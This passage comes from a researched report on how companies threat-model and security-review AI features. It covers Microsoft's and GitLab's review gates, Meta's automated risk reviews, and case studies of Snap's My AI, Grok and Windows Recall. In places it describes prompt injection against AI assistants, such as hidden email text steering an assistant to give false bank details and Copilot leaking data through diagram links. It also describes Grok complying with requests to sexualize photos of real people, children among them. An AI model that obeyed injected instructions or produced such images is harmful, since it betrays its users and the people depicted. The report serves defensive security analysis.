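Reviews can also slow down because a company employs fewer reviewers. Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all shrunk their responsible-AI teams amid wider layoffs. If fewer people have to review the same number of products, each product waits longer, and skipping the review becomes more tempting. Security teams may have been affected differently, since they were mostly separate from the responsible-AI teams.

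### Interviews with red teamers

Journalists tend to hear from people with a grievance, so academic interviews are a useful check, though an imperfect one. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI for harmful behavior or worked closely with testers. In 11 interviews the testing came after the software had been built, and in four it came just before release.

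When testing comes late, any flaw it finds is hard to fix. One participant's team attacked a weather prediction system and found that it could pause the sensors that fed the AI. The flaw was in the architecture, and the defenders couldn't fix it. Leaders who had at first been amused by the fake disaster reports became furious and ordered the team to stop. On another project, a boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the attackers should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. A woman who tested a virtual try-on app said it was a running joke that the product director and the testers were always on opposing sides.

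An engineer quoted in the study said her e-commerce company aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out and the safest company would sacrifice customer experience. A firm that reasons this way expects to bear very little of the loss as long as another company is less compliant.

Ren and colleagues found participants partly through personal contacts. More than half had under a year's experience in this work, and several were university researchers. The study therefore can't show how common such pressure is, least of all at American software companies. But the pattern agrees with earlier work on responsible-AI staff by Ali and colleagues, which Ren and colleagues summarize. Ali's team found that staff struggled to prioritize ethics under launch pressure, to express it in numbers at companies that rely on metrics, and to keep their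 influence when managers reorganized teams. They also found that staff took a personal risk by raising concerns.

### Developers who left security out

Incentives may not be the whole explanation. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and watched 14 of them complete a programming task with an AI coding assistant. The tasks did not mention security, but in each one a developer could make a security mistake. One task was to write code that lets users update their profiles, and another was to repair an upload function that mixed up different people's files.

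None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first instructions to the assistant, even though they had just discussed it in an interview. (Bappy and colleagues put the number who left it out at 12 in one passage and 14 everywhere else.) Only two caught security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the assistant's profile code accepted the user ID in each request without checking it, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. Neither seniority nor experience with AI predicted who would do well.

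The developers asked only for code that worked, even though no executive was waiting for it and no bonus depended on it. This suggests that habit and the design of the tools matter as well as launch pressure. However, the sample was small and the stakes were low, and one participant said he would not have accepted the same result in his real job.

The interviews contain some evidence of pressure from above. One developer said that many executives were "really pushing it too much" without understanding the vulnerabilities, and several described workplaces where the push to ship quickly discouraged careful checking. Another said that work which once took a month or more could now take a week. If that speedup is typical, a three-month project now takes about three weeks, and a six-week review will look like much more of an obstacle because it takes longer than the project.

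The study shows that people who know about a risk may fail to raise it unless something in the process prompts them to. It is about AI that writes software, so it doesn't measure whether companies threat model the AI features they sell.

### The case for launching early

Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company should release new technology to the public as soon as possible, because feedback would improve it faster. Anderson's point that different testers find different bugs supports this, since even a large team inside the company will miss some that an outsider finds. Millions of users will also try things that no tester would think of. If a flaw will surface only in public use, six more weeks of private testing just delay its discovery.

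Anderson and Moore report some support for this from ordinary software. Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure of vulnerabilities made companies fix them faster, and that the number of reported vulnerabilities fell over time. However, the number of attacks rose, so customers bore some of the harm while companies learned.

The argument works better for testing than for threat modeling. Bugs scattered through millions of lines of code are hard to find in advance, and more users help find them. But a team can see Willison's lethal trifecta in an email assistant's data flow diagram before launch.

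Early release also helps only if the company acts on what it learns. Microsoft told Semafor that it had tested a chat feature in India since late 2020 and that the lessons had helped shape the new Bing. Semafor also found that early testers had already reported problems with the chatbot, yet Microsoft still had to restrict it after the launch. A limited preview with willing users is a sensible compromise because it exposes fewer people while the company learns. Gennai described Bard's launch in roughly these terms.

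Companies with large business customers probably bear more of the loss than the example assumes, because a breach loses them sales. This may explain an exception at Google. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except in Google Cloud, which sells to businesses and reviewed both its customer deals and its products. Companies also hold some releases back. Axios' *Big tech companies trip in race to take AI mainstream* (2024) reported that Microsoft delayed its Recall feature for Windows over privacy and security concerns.

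However, business customers can only punish what they find out about, and they can't always leave. Anderson describes how the cost of switching locks customers in, and retrofitted features are added to the kind of product where that cost is high. A company that has kept ten years of mail and documents with one supplier won't move them because of one flaw in an assistant, while a startup with a new AI product might lose most of its customers over the same flaw. But the supplier of an old and popular product has much more revenue at risk, so losing even a few customers could cost more than the review. Which effect is larger will vary by company, and none of the reporting on Google, Microsoft or OpenAI includes the figures needed to compare them.

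## How do security review gates work, and how can an AI feature miss them?

Even a company willing to delay a launch for a security review has to notice that a feature needs one. A review gate depends on rules about which changes go through it, who describes each change to the reviewers, and who can let a product ship anyway. Most companies keep these rules private, but Microsoft publishes a good deal about its own, as does GitLab, which makes a platform for storing, checking and releasing code. Both companies have added AI assistants to older products.

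### Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft has required its teams to follow its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) since 2004. Teams must update their threat models as the software changes, and Microsoft checks the models for accuracy and completeness before it releases a product. According to Microsoft's *Learn how security and privacy reviews support secure deployment*, central tools track which services, features and AI models need a review. Before a release, a security manager and a privacy manager each verify that the team has completed a list of tasks, such as resolving any security exceptions found in testing.

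The fullest public account of how Microsoft handles a dispute over a security review is *Phase 5*, a 2012 guide that the company offered as an example and not as its exact process for every product. It describes a Final Security Review lasting from a few days to six weeks, in which a security advisor reviewed the threat models, the results of automated tools, and the problems the team had put off. A team that couldn't meet a requirement asked the advisor for an exception, which the advisor could grant if the overall risk was tolerable. If the two sides couldn't agree, they wrote a joint report for the head of the business unit and the executive responsible for security, and the product could not ship unless senior management decided the matter. The advisor could therefore block a release, but an executive who wanted the product to ship had a say in whether to lift the block.

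Microsoft's *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance* gives other companies similar advice about exceptions. The team should write down why it needs an exception, what it will do to reduce the risk in the meantime, how it will eventually comply, and when the exception expires. The more severe the risk, the more senior the manager who must approve it. It also recommends reviewing an exception again when the risk changes. That would apply to a case like ServiceNow's, where an AI agent turned a minor weakness into a serious one. But the team adding an agent may not know that another team has an exception on file.

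Microsoft (2026) announced in February that it was extending the SDL to cover AI in six areas: threat modeling, monitoring, AI memory, agent identities and permissions, model publishing, and ways to shut an AI system down. Microsoft acknowledged that traditional threat models don't account for prompt injection, and that model updates, new tools and changing agent behavior "outpace traditional review processes". It promised practical guidance on each area in the following months. The announcement is good evidence of what Microsoft thought its process lacked, but it doesn't show how many features had already gone through the older version.

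### GitLab's reviews

At GitLab, the engineers building a feature usually decide whether to ask for a security review. GitLab's *Application Security Review Process* lists 16 kinds of change that call for one, including a new way to log in, a change to permissions, and any code that handles user-supplied data. The security team then gives the request a priority from 1 to 4, based mainly on how sensitive the data is and whether the feature has had vulnerabilities before. A review can include a threat model, a close reading of the code, and tests on the running software. GitLab says every new feature would ideally get some threat modeling.

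GitLab lets code changes go ahead without security approval and describes its reviews as "guardrails instead of a gate". Engineers may also wait a long time for a review. GitLab's *AppSec Review Template Process* says that since November 2023 the team has focused only on top-priority reviews and threat models, because it lacks the capacity for more.

GitLab's *Support for features in different stages of development* sets stricter rules for the last stage, "general availability", when GitLab considers a feature ready for any customer at any scale. Before reaching this stage, a feature needs a completed security review. If the review is only partly complete, the company's top executives must approve the release, and they must also sign a risk acceptance for any severe vulnerability that ships. Teams are supposed to imagine discovering a problem after the feature is fully released. If they would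 declare an incident and rush out a fix, the feature isn't ready. This test is useful because it makes it harder for teams to dismiss a flaw before launch that they would treat as urgent afterward.

According to GitLab's *Draft* of a handbook update, teams had lacked written guidance on the security gates, the exception process and who could approve what, and the handbook had "TODO" notes where the security requirements belonged.

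### How a scoring form sorts an AI feature

GitLab is also doing a dry run of its draft *Security Review Framework*, which uses a form to decide how much review a feature gets. The product team first answers 12 yes-or-no questions, and the answers determine whether the feature goes to the application security team, the infrastructure team, both or neither. For an application review, the product team then scores the feature on five scales. If the total is 12 or more, security engineers write a threat model. If it is lower, the product team works through a checklist and runs automated scans itself, and nobody has to write a threat model.

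Suppose a team adds a panel that summarizes the comments on a bug report. Here are two ways to fill in the form.

| Scale | As an improvement to an old page | As a new AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Data (reads untrusted text) | 3 | 3 |
| Exposure (widely used, behind permissions) | 3 | 3 |
| Architecture | 2 (inside the trust boundary) | 3 (connects to a service outside it) |
| Type of work | 2 (enhancement) | 3 (new feature) |
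| Publicity at launch | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 13 |
| Result | Checklist | Threat model |

An engineer could defend either column. The people who choose between them have their own schedule riding on the choice, though they could pick the first column without being dishonest.

Publicity can add up to three points. With a major announcement, the panel would score 13 even in the first column and get a threat model. Under this form, the AI assistants that companies advertise most heavily are therefore less likely to go without a threat model than a small AI button that a team adds without announcing it.

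### Ways to miss the gate

Some AI features have plausibly avoided a threat model because someone classed them as small changes, but there is little direct evidence because companies don't publish their completed forms. Microsoft anticipated dishonesty, and under its 2012 guide, a team that falsely claimed to be exempt from the SDL failed the review immediately. An honest misjudgment is harder to catch because the form looks the same as one for a feature that really is minor.

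A form may also contain no question about AI models. GitLab's 16 triggers and 12 draft questions, for example, include none. Either list would probably still catch an AI assistant, because reading users' comments involves user-supplied data and running on another company's model involves a third-party service. GitLab also recommends a review for features that touch on its *Secure coding development guidelines*, which include a section on AI. That section lists prompt injection as something teams should consider when they threat model. An older GitLab checklist for AI experiments required a security review only if the experiment introduced a new service or data store that handled the company's most sensitive data. An assistant that worked entirely through existing services would not have met that condition.

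The host product's earlier approval creates a different problem, because a team may get its AI feature reviewed but leave the older parts of the product out of the review. Microsoft tells teams to limit threat modeling mainly to the features they are developing and the systems those features directly interface with. A team could have followed that advice and still missed the Teams service that leaked the data in EchoLeak. The attacks on Copilot and the code editors show that old features were left exposed, but not that reviewers left them out because they were already approved.

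Previews are the clearest case in which written rules let a company release a feature before it passes the usual security checks. GitLab's policy doesn't require a completed security review for experimental and beta features, but they must be off until a customer turns them on and must not put other customers on the same servers at risk. Microsoft's 2012 guide let teams release alpha and beta versions that didn't yet meet its security requirements, as long as they met its privacy requirements. In its November 2026 terms for Azure, its cloud platform, Microsoft says that previews of generative AI features are not intended for live use, and that preview models may be easier to jailbreak, or persuade to break their safety rules. Microsoft warns in other terms that previews may come with reduced security commitments.

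This is a reasonable bargain when the customer who accepts the risk also bears it. An email assistant is a harder case, because Alice can switch on a preview but the people who wrote to her had no say. The rules are public, but there is usually no public record of whether a particular company used the label to put off a threat model. Google called Bard an "experiment", but its reviewers did evaluate the chatbot before launch.

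The best-documented gap concerns changes made after approval. GitLab's *Model Migration Process* allows one to two weeks to move a feature to a newer model from the same supplier, such as from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7. It divides the work among four teams, none of them a security team, and includes no step for revisiting the threat model. GitLab's *AI feature development playbook* puts security validation before launch and lists prompt changes and model migrations among the improvements made after launch.

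A new model may be more or less likely than the old one to obey an instruction hidden in a comment. GitLab requires teams to run evaluations, which could detect the difference if they include attacks. It also releases the change to a few users first and can switch back quickly. A gradual release is good at revealing slow servers and bad summaries, but it won't reveal a weakness that no attacker has tried to exploit yet. Adding a tool matters even more than changing the model. If a team lets an approved assistant send email, the old threat model was written for a system that could do much less damage.

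Some safeguards could catch these changes later. Microsoft lists a semi-annual SDL review among the controls that outside auditors examine for Azure, although a product's model may change twice in the six months between reviews. GitLab's *AI Security Working Group* (2025) set a goal of automatically blocking code changes that fall short of the company's AI security standards. The public record so far shows a missing step in GitLab's procedure but no resulting harm, although harm is plausible.

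A company can also bypass the gate, as Microsoft reportedly did with its trial of GPT-4 in India, and better questions on a form would not have prevented that.

### Why a small rise in requests causes long delays

Suppose one security team can complete 10 reviews a week on average and receives 8 requests. It seems to have plenty of time, but requests don't arrive evenly and some reviews take much longer than others, so a line sometimes forms. The simplest model of such a line assumes that requests arrive at random, that the length of a review also varies at random (following an exponential distribution), and that the team handles one request at a time in order. The average time from request to finished review, in weeks, is then

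1 / (reviews the team can do per week − requests per week).

With 8 requests that is 1 / (10 − 8), or half a week. With 9.5 requests it is 1 / (10 − 9.5), or two weeks.

| Requests per week | Share of time the team is busy | Average time to a finished review | Average number of unfinished requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | Half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
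| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks | 99 |

A 19% rise in requests, from 8 to 9.5 a week, quadruples the time from request to finished review. This happens because the team catches up during its slack time, which the rise cuts from 20% of the week to 5%. At 10 or more requests a week, the backlog keeps growing.

The same arithmetic shows why exceptions tempt managers who already want to launch. At 9.5 requests a week, excusing three features every two weeks brings the load back to 8 and the average time back to half a week. Every other team gets its review sooner, and the downside goes unnoticed unless one of the excused features fails. Hiring enough staff to do 11 reviews a week would also cut the average time, from two weeks to about five days, but it costs money and an exception appears not to.

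Real teams don't handle requests strictly in the order they arrive. GitLab puts urgent requests first, so the wait is short for a new login system and very long for a low-priority feature. Requests also bunch up before big product announcements, which makes delays longer than the formula predicts. GitLab's draft framework partly addresses this by making any request that arrives less than 10 days before the next development cycle wait for the cycle after that.

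### Meta's automated reviews

A company can also shorten the review queue by having software do the reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that, until recently, human evaluators carried out almost all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews. They checked whether a new feature on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could violate privacy, harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. According to internal documents obtained by NPR, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. An AI system would approve most updates, including changes to Meta's algorithms and new safety features.

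Under the new process, according to TipRanks' summary of the report, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks the AI had identified and the requirements the team must meet before launch. The documents covered sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta answered that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues".

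Both accounts could be true if about nine in ten changes at Meta are low-risk, which is believable for a company that constantly adjusts its apps. The risk for a retrofitted AI feature is that the system won't recognize it as novel. The system relies on the product team's answers, so it has the same weakness as GitLab's form, and there may be no human reviewer to ask why a "new panel" needs access to private messages.

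In the queue example, automating 90% of the 9.5 weekly requests would leave human reviewers with about one a week. They could finish it in about half a working day, or spend far longer on it without creating a backlog. Automation could improve the reviews that matter most, as long as the company keeps the reviewers and sorts requests correctly. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization as it moved from manual to automated reviews, so the company seems to have taken at least part of the benefit as savings.

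Meta can't abolish these reviews altogether, because an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required privacy reviews of product updates since 2012, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. Meta said it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy program. NPR described the automation as part of a wider push at Meta to update its apps faster, which had also ended the company's fact-checking program.

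### What reviewers can cover, and what threat modeling achieves

Microsoft advises companies to save human reviews for their most critical scenarios. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports that Microsoft's own AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. The team also built software to automate some of its attacks, because testing by hand could not cover enough of the possible risks. Microsoft hasn't published the number of AI features it shipped in the same period, so outsiders can't calculate what share the team tested. Most small AI features probably get no threat model beyond the product team's own.

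Some evidence suggests that ordinary staff can do threat modeling well. In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) taught a formal threat modeling method to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 were using it regularly without further prompting. Within 120 days, the defenses they designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented attackers from taking over five privileged accounts, and dealt with three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers.

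These results are impressive for a short training course, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvements might have happened anyway. The participants were also security staff whose job was to protect the city, whereas a product team has a launch date to meet and its members may have no experience defending systems.

Verreydt and colleagues (2024) looked at conditions closer to those of a software company. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, they interviewed practitioners at large Dutch organizations about threat modeling. The practitioners valued it for uncovering threats and for making developers more aware of security. They had trouble deciding what to include, getting architecture documentation, extending the practice to more teams, and following up on the results. Documentation is probably even harder to get when an AI feature is added to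 an old product, because the people who designed the older parts may have left.

The Dutch organizations also considered developers' own motivation more important than making threat modeling compulsory. Interviews can't show that voluntary threat models are better, and a company that relies on volunteers will miss the teams that don't see a risk. But a stricter gate alone may lead teams to complete more forms without thinking more carefully about what a stranger's email could make the assistant do.

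## What do the records of actual launches show?

Snap recorded a high risk to teenagers in a form it completed before adding an AI chatbot to its messaging app, Snapchat. Outsiders know this only because a regulator demanded the form. Most launches leave no such record, but three are fairly well documented: Snapchat's My AI, the Grok chatbot on X, and Recall, a Windows feature that records the screen. Microsoft launched Recall a second time after publishing its security design, so the two launches can be compared.

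### Snapchat's My AI

My AI appears in a user's list of chats with friends. When someone sends it a message, Snap passes the message to OpenAI's model along with some earlier messages, Snap's instructions, whether the user is under 18, and the user's city if they share their location. If the message suggests that the user wants to buy something, Snap also sends it to Microsoft, which supplies an ad. These details come from *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

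Snap began considering the idea in January 2023, launched My AI for paying subscribers at most eight weeks later, on February 27, and opened it to all users on April 19. In the launch post, *Say Hi to My AI* (2023), Snap called the chatbot experimental, warned that it "can be tricked into saying just about anything", and apologized in advance for its "many deficiencies". Starting with subscribers limited how many people a flawed chatbot could reach, but those people were unusually young. Before the wider release, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17, compared with about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK in 2024.

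Snap wrote five versions of its data protection impact assessment for My AI.

| Version | Date | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|
| First | February 24, 2023 | Three days before the launch for subscribers |
| Second | April 13, 2023 | Six days before the launch for all users |
| Third | May 19, 2023 | The regulator formally demanded every version |
| Fourth | May 26, 2023 | Snap sent this version to the regulator |
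| Fifth | November 22, 2023 | Seven weeks after the regulator threatened to stop My AI in the UK |

The first four versions of Snap's risk assessment all stated that My AI's risks would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17. Snap rated harm to this group as probable and significant, and the overall risk as high. It still rated the risk "high" after its safeguards and marked it "accepted", which, read literally, means it accepted a high risk to children. The remaining high risk should also have delayed the launch, because a company that finds one has to consult the regulator before it starts using the data.

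Snap said the rating was a mistake. According to a senior executive's witness statement, staff had decided at meetings from February 22 to 24 that the remaining risk was medium, but someone recorded it wrongly and nobody noticed when the team reused the text. The regulator accepted this explanation but noted that Snap's account had been inconsistent and that a supposedly rigorous process had repeated an important error four times. If the explanation is right, Snap didn't knowingly launch with a high risk to children, but nobody read the most important line of the form very carefully.

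The regulator listed other gaps in a preliminary notice in October 2023. Snap hadn't properly explained how it used conversations to choose advertisements or how long it kept different kinds of data. It hadn't considered whether people would tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search box, or whether teenagers would understand what happened to their messages. The first two versions contained no extra safeguards for teenagers. In the ICO's press release, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), Commissioner John Edwards said the provisional findings suggested a "worrying failure" to assess the risks before launch.

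The first three versions relied on a notice that told new users not to share confidential or sensitive information with My AI. After the launch, Snap removed that warning from the notice but left it on a support page, and its assessments didn't explain why. The reviewers had counted on a warning that many users would no longer see, which is a small example of the problem with changes made after approval.

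In response to the preliminary notice, Snap said that My AI had gone through "a robust legal and privacy review process" before its release, according to PYMNTS's *Snap Faces Potential Suspension of AI Chatbot in UK*. The forms may understate the work, since Snap told the regulator that its detailed assessments were in separate internal documents. Engadget's *Snapchat is expanding ChatGPT-powered ‘My AI’ service to all users* reported in April 2023 that Snap had trained the chatbot to consider a user's age, after The Washington Post found it having inappropriate conversations with testers posing as teenagers. The second assessment, from the same month, didn't list this safeguard, so the engineers may have added it before the forms recorded it.

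The regulator got these documents only after repeated requests. Snap asked the regulator for a meeting in March 2023, but it didn't take place until April 20, the day after My AI became available to everyone. When the regulator asked informally for the impact assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document". After the formal demand in May, Snap sent three of the versions with parts blacked out, and it supplied complete copies only when the regulator insisted.

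The Utah Division of Consumer Protection (2025) sued Snap for allegedly misleading parents and children about Snapchat's safety. States Newsroom's *Previously redacted details in Utah's Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, senior engineering managers at Snap called the My AI rollout "reckless" because it had not been tested enough. The state chose that quote from Snap's internal messages to support its case, but it is the only public evidence of what Snap's engineers thought. The complaint also quotes employees warning that My AI could be tricked into saying just about anything, though Snap's launch post had already used the same words. Snap replied that it had added safety and privacy protections since the launch and was still evaluating the chatbot.

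The fifth assessment was much better. It described step by step what happened to a user's message, examined seven risks, and explained each rating and why Snap had rejected certain safeguards. It also checked My AI against all 15 principles of the UK's code on designing online services for children. Snap also rewrote the notice for new users to tell teenagers to ask an adult if they were unsure about an answer, and it let parents turn My AI off.

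The regulator closed the case in May 2024 without finding a breach, largely because Snap had by then produced a proper assessment. The preliminary notice had proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data in My AI only until it did so. The decision covers Snap's compliance as of November 22, 2023, nearly nine months after the launch. The regulator called the earlier risk assessments "cursory" but made no final ruling on whether launching with them broke the law.

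The regulator, the ICO, called the case a "warning shot" in *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024). The law firm Slaughter and May saw a risk that companies would learn to comply only once the regulator stepped in, although the firm added that Snap may have earned lenient treatment by raising My AI first. The case is almost entirely about privacy and children's safety, and it doesn't show whether anyone at Snap modeled deliberate attacks. Such attacks mattered less for My AI than they would for an email assistant because My AI could only write replies.

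### Grok on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X (formerly Twitter). In late 2025 and early 2026, many X users had it alter photos of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in sexualized positions. Legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites research by a campaign group that found at least 23,000 sexual images of children.

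Grok did what users asked, so nobody had to hack it. Threat modeling is supposed to cover this kind of misuse as well as attacks. Building Grok into X made the misuse worse, because X supplied photos to start from and an audience for the results. Users of a separate image generator have to find both themselves.

X has published three of the annual risk reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it judged that its controls were working. The sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with age checks and minors' access to the platform. Such measures can't protect a child whose photo someone else uploads, and that child may not have an account.

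Companies that added AI agents to code editors seem to have examined the new agent but not the old editor. X's reports, by contrast, covered the old social network but not the AI. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was either part of X's service or a related system that the law also covers. No regulator or court has confirmed that interpretation. X may have assessed Grok in unpublished documents, but if so, the assessment didn't prevent the misuse.

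Outsiders could check that Grok was missing from the reports, and anyone on X could see the images. What happened inside the company is less certain. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. The two or three people don't include whoever moderated X itself, but so few could hardly have reviewed every new image feature while also dealing with what users were already doing.

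Two regulators are still investigating. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened its case on January 12, 2026 (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It is examining, among other things, whether X carried out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content. The duty to carry out this assessment took effect in March 2025, months before the scandal.

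On October 14, 2026, Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to illegal content, setting aside its questions about X's duties to children. It did this after discovering that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a problem X fixed immediately. That problem had no direct connection to the reports about Grok, so the fix isn't evidence that X has since reviewed Grok properly. Ofcom has so far made no findings on illegal content or on X's duties to children, and it aims to publish another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

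The European Commission's investigation under the Digital Services Act was also unresolved in early December 2026. Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that a platform can't leave an integrated service out of its risk reports. Without such a ruling, any large platform could keep a retrofitted chatbot out of its assessment by treating it as a separate product. X said in its risk reports that its controls were adequate. If Ofcom provisionally finds a breach, X will be able to respond before the final decision.

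### Windows Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, for a new line of computers due on June 18. Recall takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds, and an AI model on the computer analyzes the images so that users can search for anything they have seen. Windows had never kept such a record. A message that disappears from a chat app could remain in a snapshot, where the app's protections don't apply.

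Little is known about how Microsoft reviewed the first version of Recall. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2024) reported that Recall had received little or no external testing because Microsoft wanted to surprise people at launch. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) mentions "early internal testing", but only to describe what people liked about Recall and which apps they excluded from it. Microsoft's development rules required a threat model, but the company hasn't published one for this version. Microsoft had declared security its top priority 17 days before it announced Recall, and it was tying part of its top executives' pay to security.

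Outsiders soon found that Recall's database was unencrypted and that any app on the computer could extract it, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. Microsoft had said that the snapshots were encrypted. The two claims probably concern different attackers. Disk encryption protects the data if someone steals a laptop that is switched off, but programs running on the laptop can read the files once the owner logs in. A reviewer who threat modeled the design could have judged it safe only by leaving out malicious software and considering just thieves and other users of the computer.

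On June 7, Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Before searching, users would also have to prove they were present by signing in with Windows Hello, which uses a face, fingerprint or PIN. Microsoft also encrypted the search database. Six days later, it withdrew Recall from the June 18 launch and said volunteer testers would get it first.

Microsoft presented all of this as a response to feedback. It didn't say whether its own reviewers had raised the same problems, so outsiders can't tell whether the company missed the threat or accepted it. Leaving the feature off by default is technically simple, but it lowers adoption.

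The four weeks between the announcement and the planned release helped a lot, because outsiders could object before ordinary customers had the feature. By contrast, Snap gave My AI to its first users the same week it announced the feature.

### Recall's second launch

Before releasing Recall again, Microsoft described the new design in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). The post names several possible attackers, including malicious software, other users and people with administrator rights, and explains what should stop each one. It is much closer to a threat model than anything Microsoft published about the first version, but it is incomplete because it doesn't list the threats Microsoft considered and decided to leave open.

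The new design moves the trust boundary. Recall now processes snapshots in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even administrators and the core of Windows can't read. It encrypts each snapshot with a separate key, and a security chip protects the keys and ties them to the user's sign-in. The design treats the Recall window as untrusted, so the window receives only the results of a search the user has authorized. That authorization expires, and Recall limits how fast it accepts queries. A filter also tries to keep passwords and card numbers out of the snapshots.

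Microsoft also listed the reviews it had done this time. Its offensive security team spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in, an outside company did its own design review and penetration test, and Microsoft completed an internal assessment of Recall's possible harms. It published none of the results, but it still disclosed more than Snap or X did before launching.

The second version of Recall was better protected, though not perfectly. Windows Central's *Anything sensitive is always encrypted* reported that other apps and users could no longer read Recall's data. But about a year after the relaunch, a researcher who had broken the first version also got into the second, according to The BL:UF. He needed only an ordinary Windows login, and did it without breaking the encryption. Microsoft responded that Recall was working as designed.

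The published design makes this dispute easier to judge because both sides can cite it. Microsoft had written that Recall must by design release whatever the user asks for, and that the time limit "restricts" malicious software trying to "ride along" with the user's sign-in, but it didn't promise to stop such software completely. Microsoft can therefore say that the attack crosses no boundary it had promised to defend. A customer might reasonably answer that the redesign was supposed to prevent software from stealing a searchable history of the screen.

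Recall's later record is also a weak test, because fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it in 2026. Criminals have little reason to write software that works on so few computers. In October 2026, Microsoft was testing another app that saves only what the user selects instead of recording the screen automatically (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). This design removes much of the threat that Recall has to guard against.

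Recall's second launch is still only a partial counterexample. Microsoft published the design after a public embarrassment, when it had to win back trust and many people were watching. The relaunch shows that a large company can redesign an AI feature around a clear list of attackers in a few months, but not that companies do so when nobody has complained.

### Failures leave more evidence than successes

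Regulators and journalists investigate features that go wrong. If a company threat models an AI feature well and nothing goes wrong, it normally doesn't publish the threat model. Anyone who studies only the public cases may therefore get a distorted idea of what most companies do.

Suppose that companies launch 1,000 AI features and threat model 800 of them. The figures are invented.

| | Threat modeled | Not threat modeled |
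|---|---|---|
| Features launched | 800 | 200 |
| Chance of a public failure | 1% | 5% |
| Public failures | 8 | 10 |

Only 20% of the features had no threat model, but 10 of the 18 failures (56%) had none, so someone who studied only the failures might conclude that most companies skip threat modeling. They also couldn't tell that threat modeling cut the chance of failure by four fifths, because that calculation requires the numbers in the first row, which companies don't publish.

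Some failures are also much easier to see than others. Grok's images appeared publicly on a large social network, but if an email assistant sent a few invoices to a stranger, the victim might never find out. The three cases come from famous companies, and two of them involve harm to children, which regulators treat as a priority. Snap itself brought My AI to the regulator's attention, so a more secretive company with an equally thin assessment might have escaped notice.

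The documents behind the Snap and X cases are legally required assessments, not threat models, so they are better evidence about privacy and safety reviews than about whether anyone considered an attacker. Of the three cases, only Recall had data theft by an attacker as its main problem, and it also has the least evidence of what the company reviewed before the announcement.

The cases show that large companies with lawyers and formal procedures have launched AI features with a weak assessment, or with none that the public can find. Estimating how often this happens would require a random sample. A regulator could draw one from all the AI features that large companies launched in a given year, including those that caused no trouble, and demand the assessments written before each launch. The UK regulator has already used such a formal demand to get the first four assessments of My AI.

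## How do bug bounty programs treat AI features?

Few outsiders see a company's risk assessments, but anyone can attack a finished feature and report what they find. Whether the company pays for the report depends on the scope of its bug bounty. The scope also roughly shows which threats the company thinks it should defend against.

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in an email can make an AI assistant give a user the wrong bank details for a supplier. If the company accepts the report, it opens a case, and engineers have to fix the flaw or explain why they won't. The company may also publish a CVE number so that customers and other researchers learn about the flaw. The next team that extends the assistant can look up the case and check its own design for the same weakness. If the company rules the report out of scope, the researcher earns nothing and will probably look for other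 kinds of flaws next time. Often the company doesn't publish a CVE number either, and it may not keep an internal record that would lead anyone to reconsider the design.

A company may fix a flaw even if its bounty program won't pay for it. In August 2025, Adam Logue reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak data through links in the diagrams it drew. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw on September 8 and fixed it by September 26, but paid him nothing because the product was outside the bounty's scope. Threat modeling suffers more when a company decides that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability, because its engineers then have nothing to fix.

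### The rules at 264 AI companies

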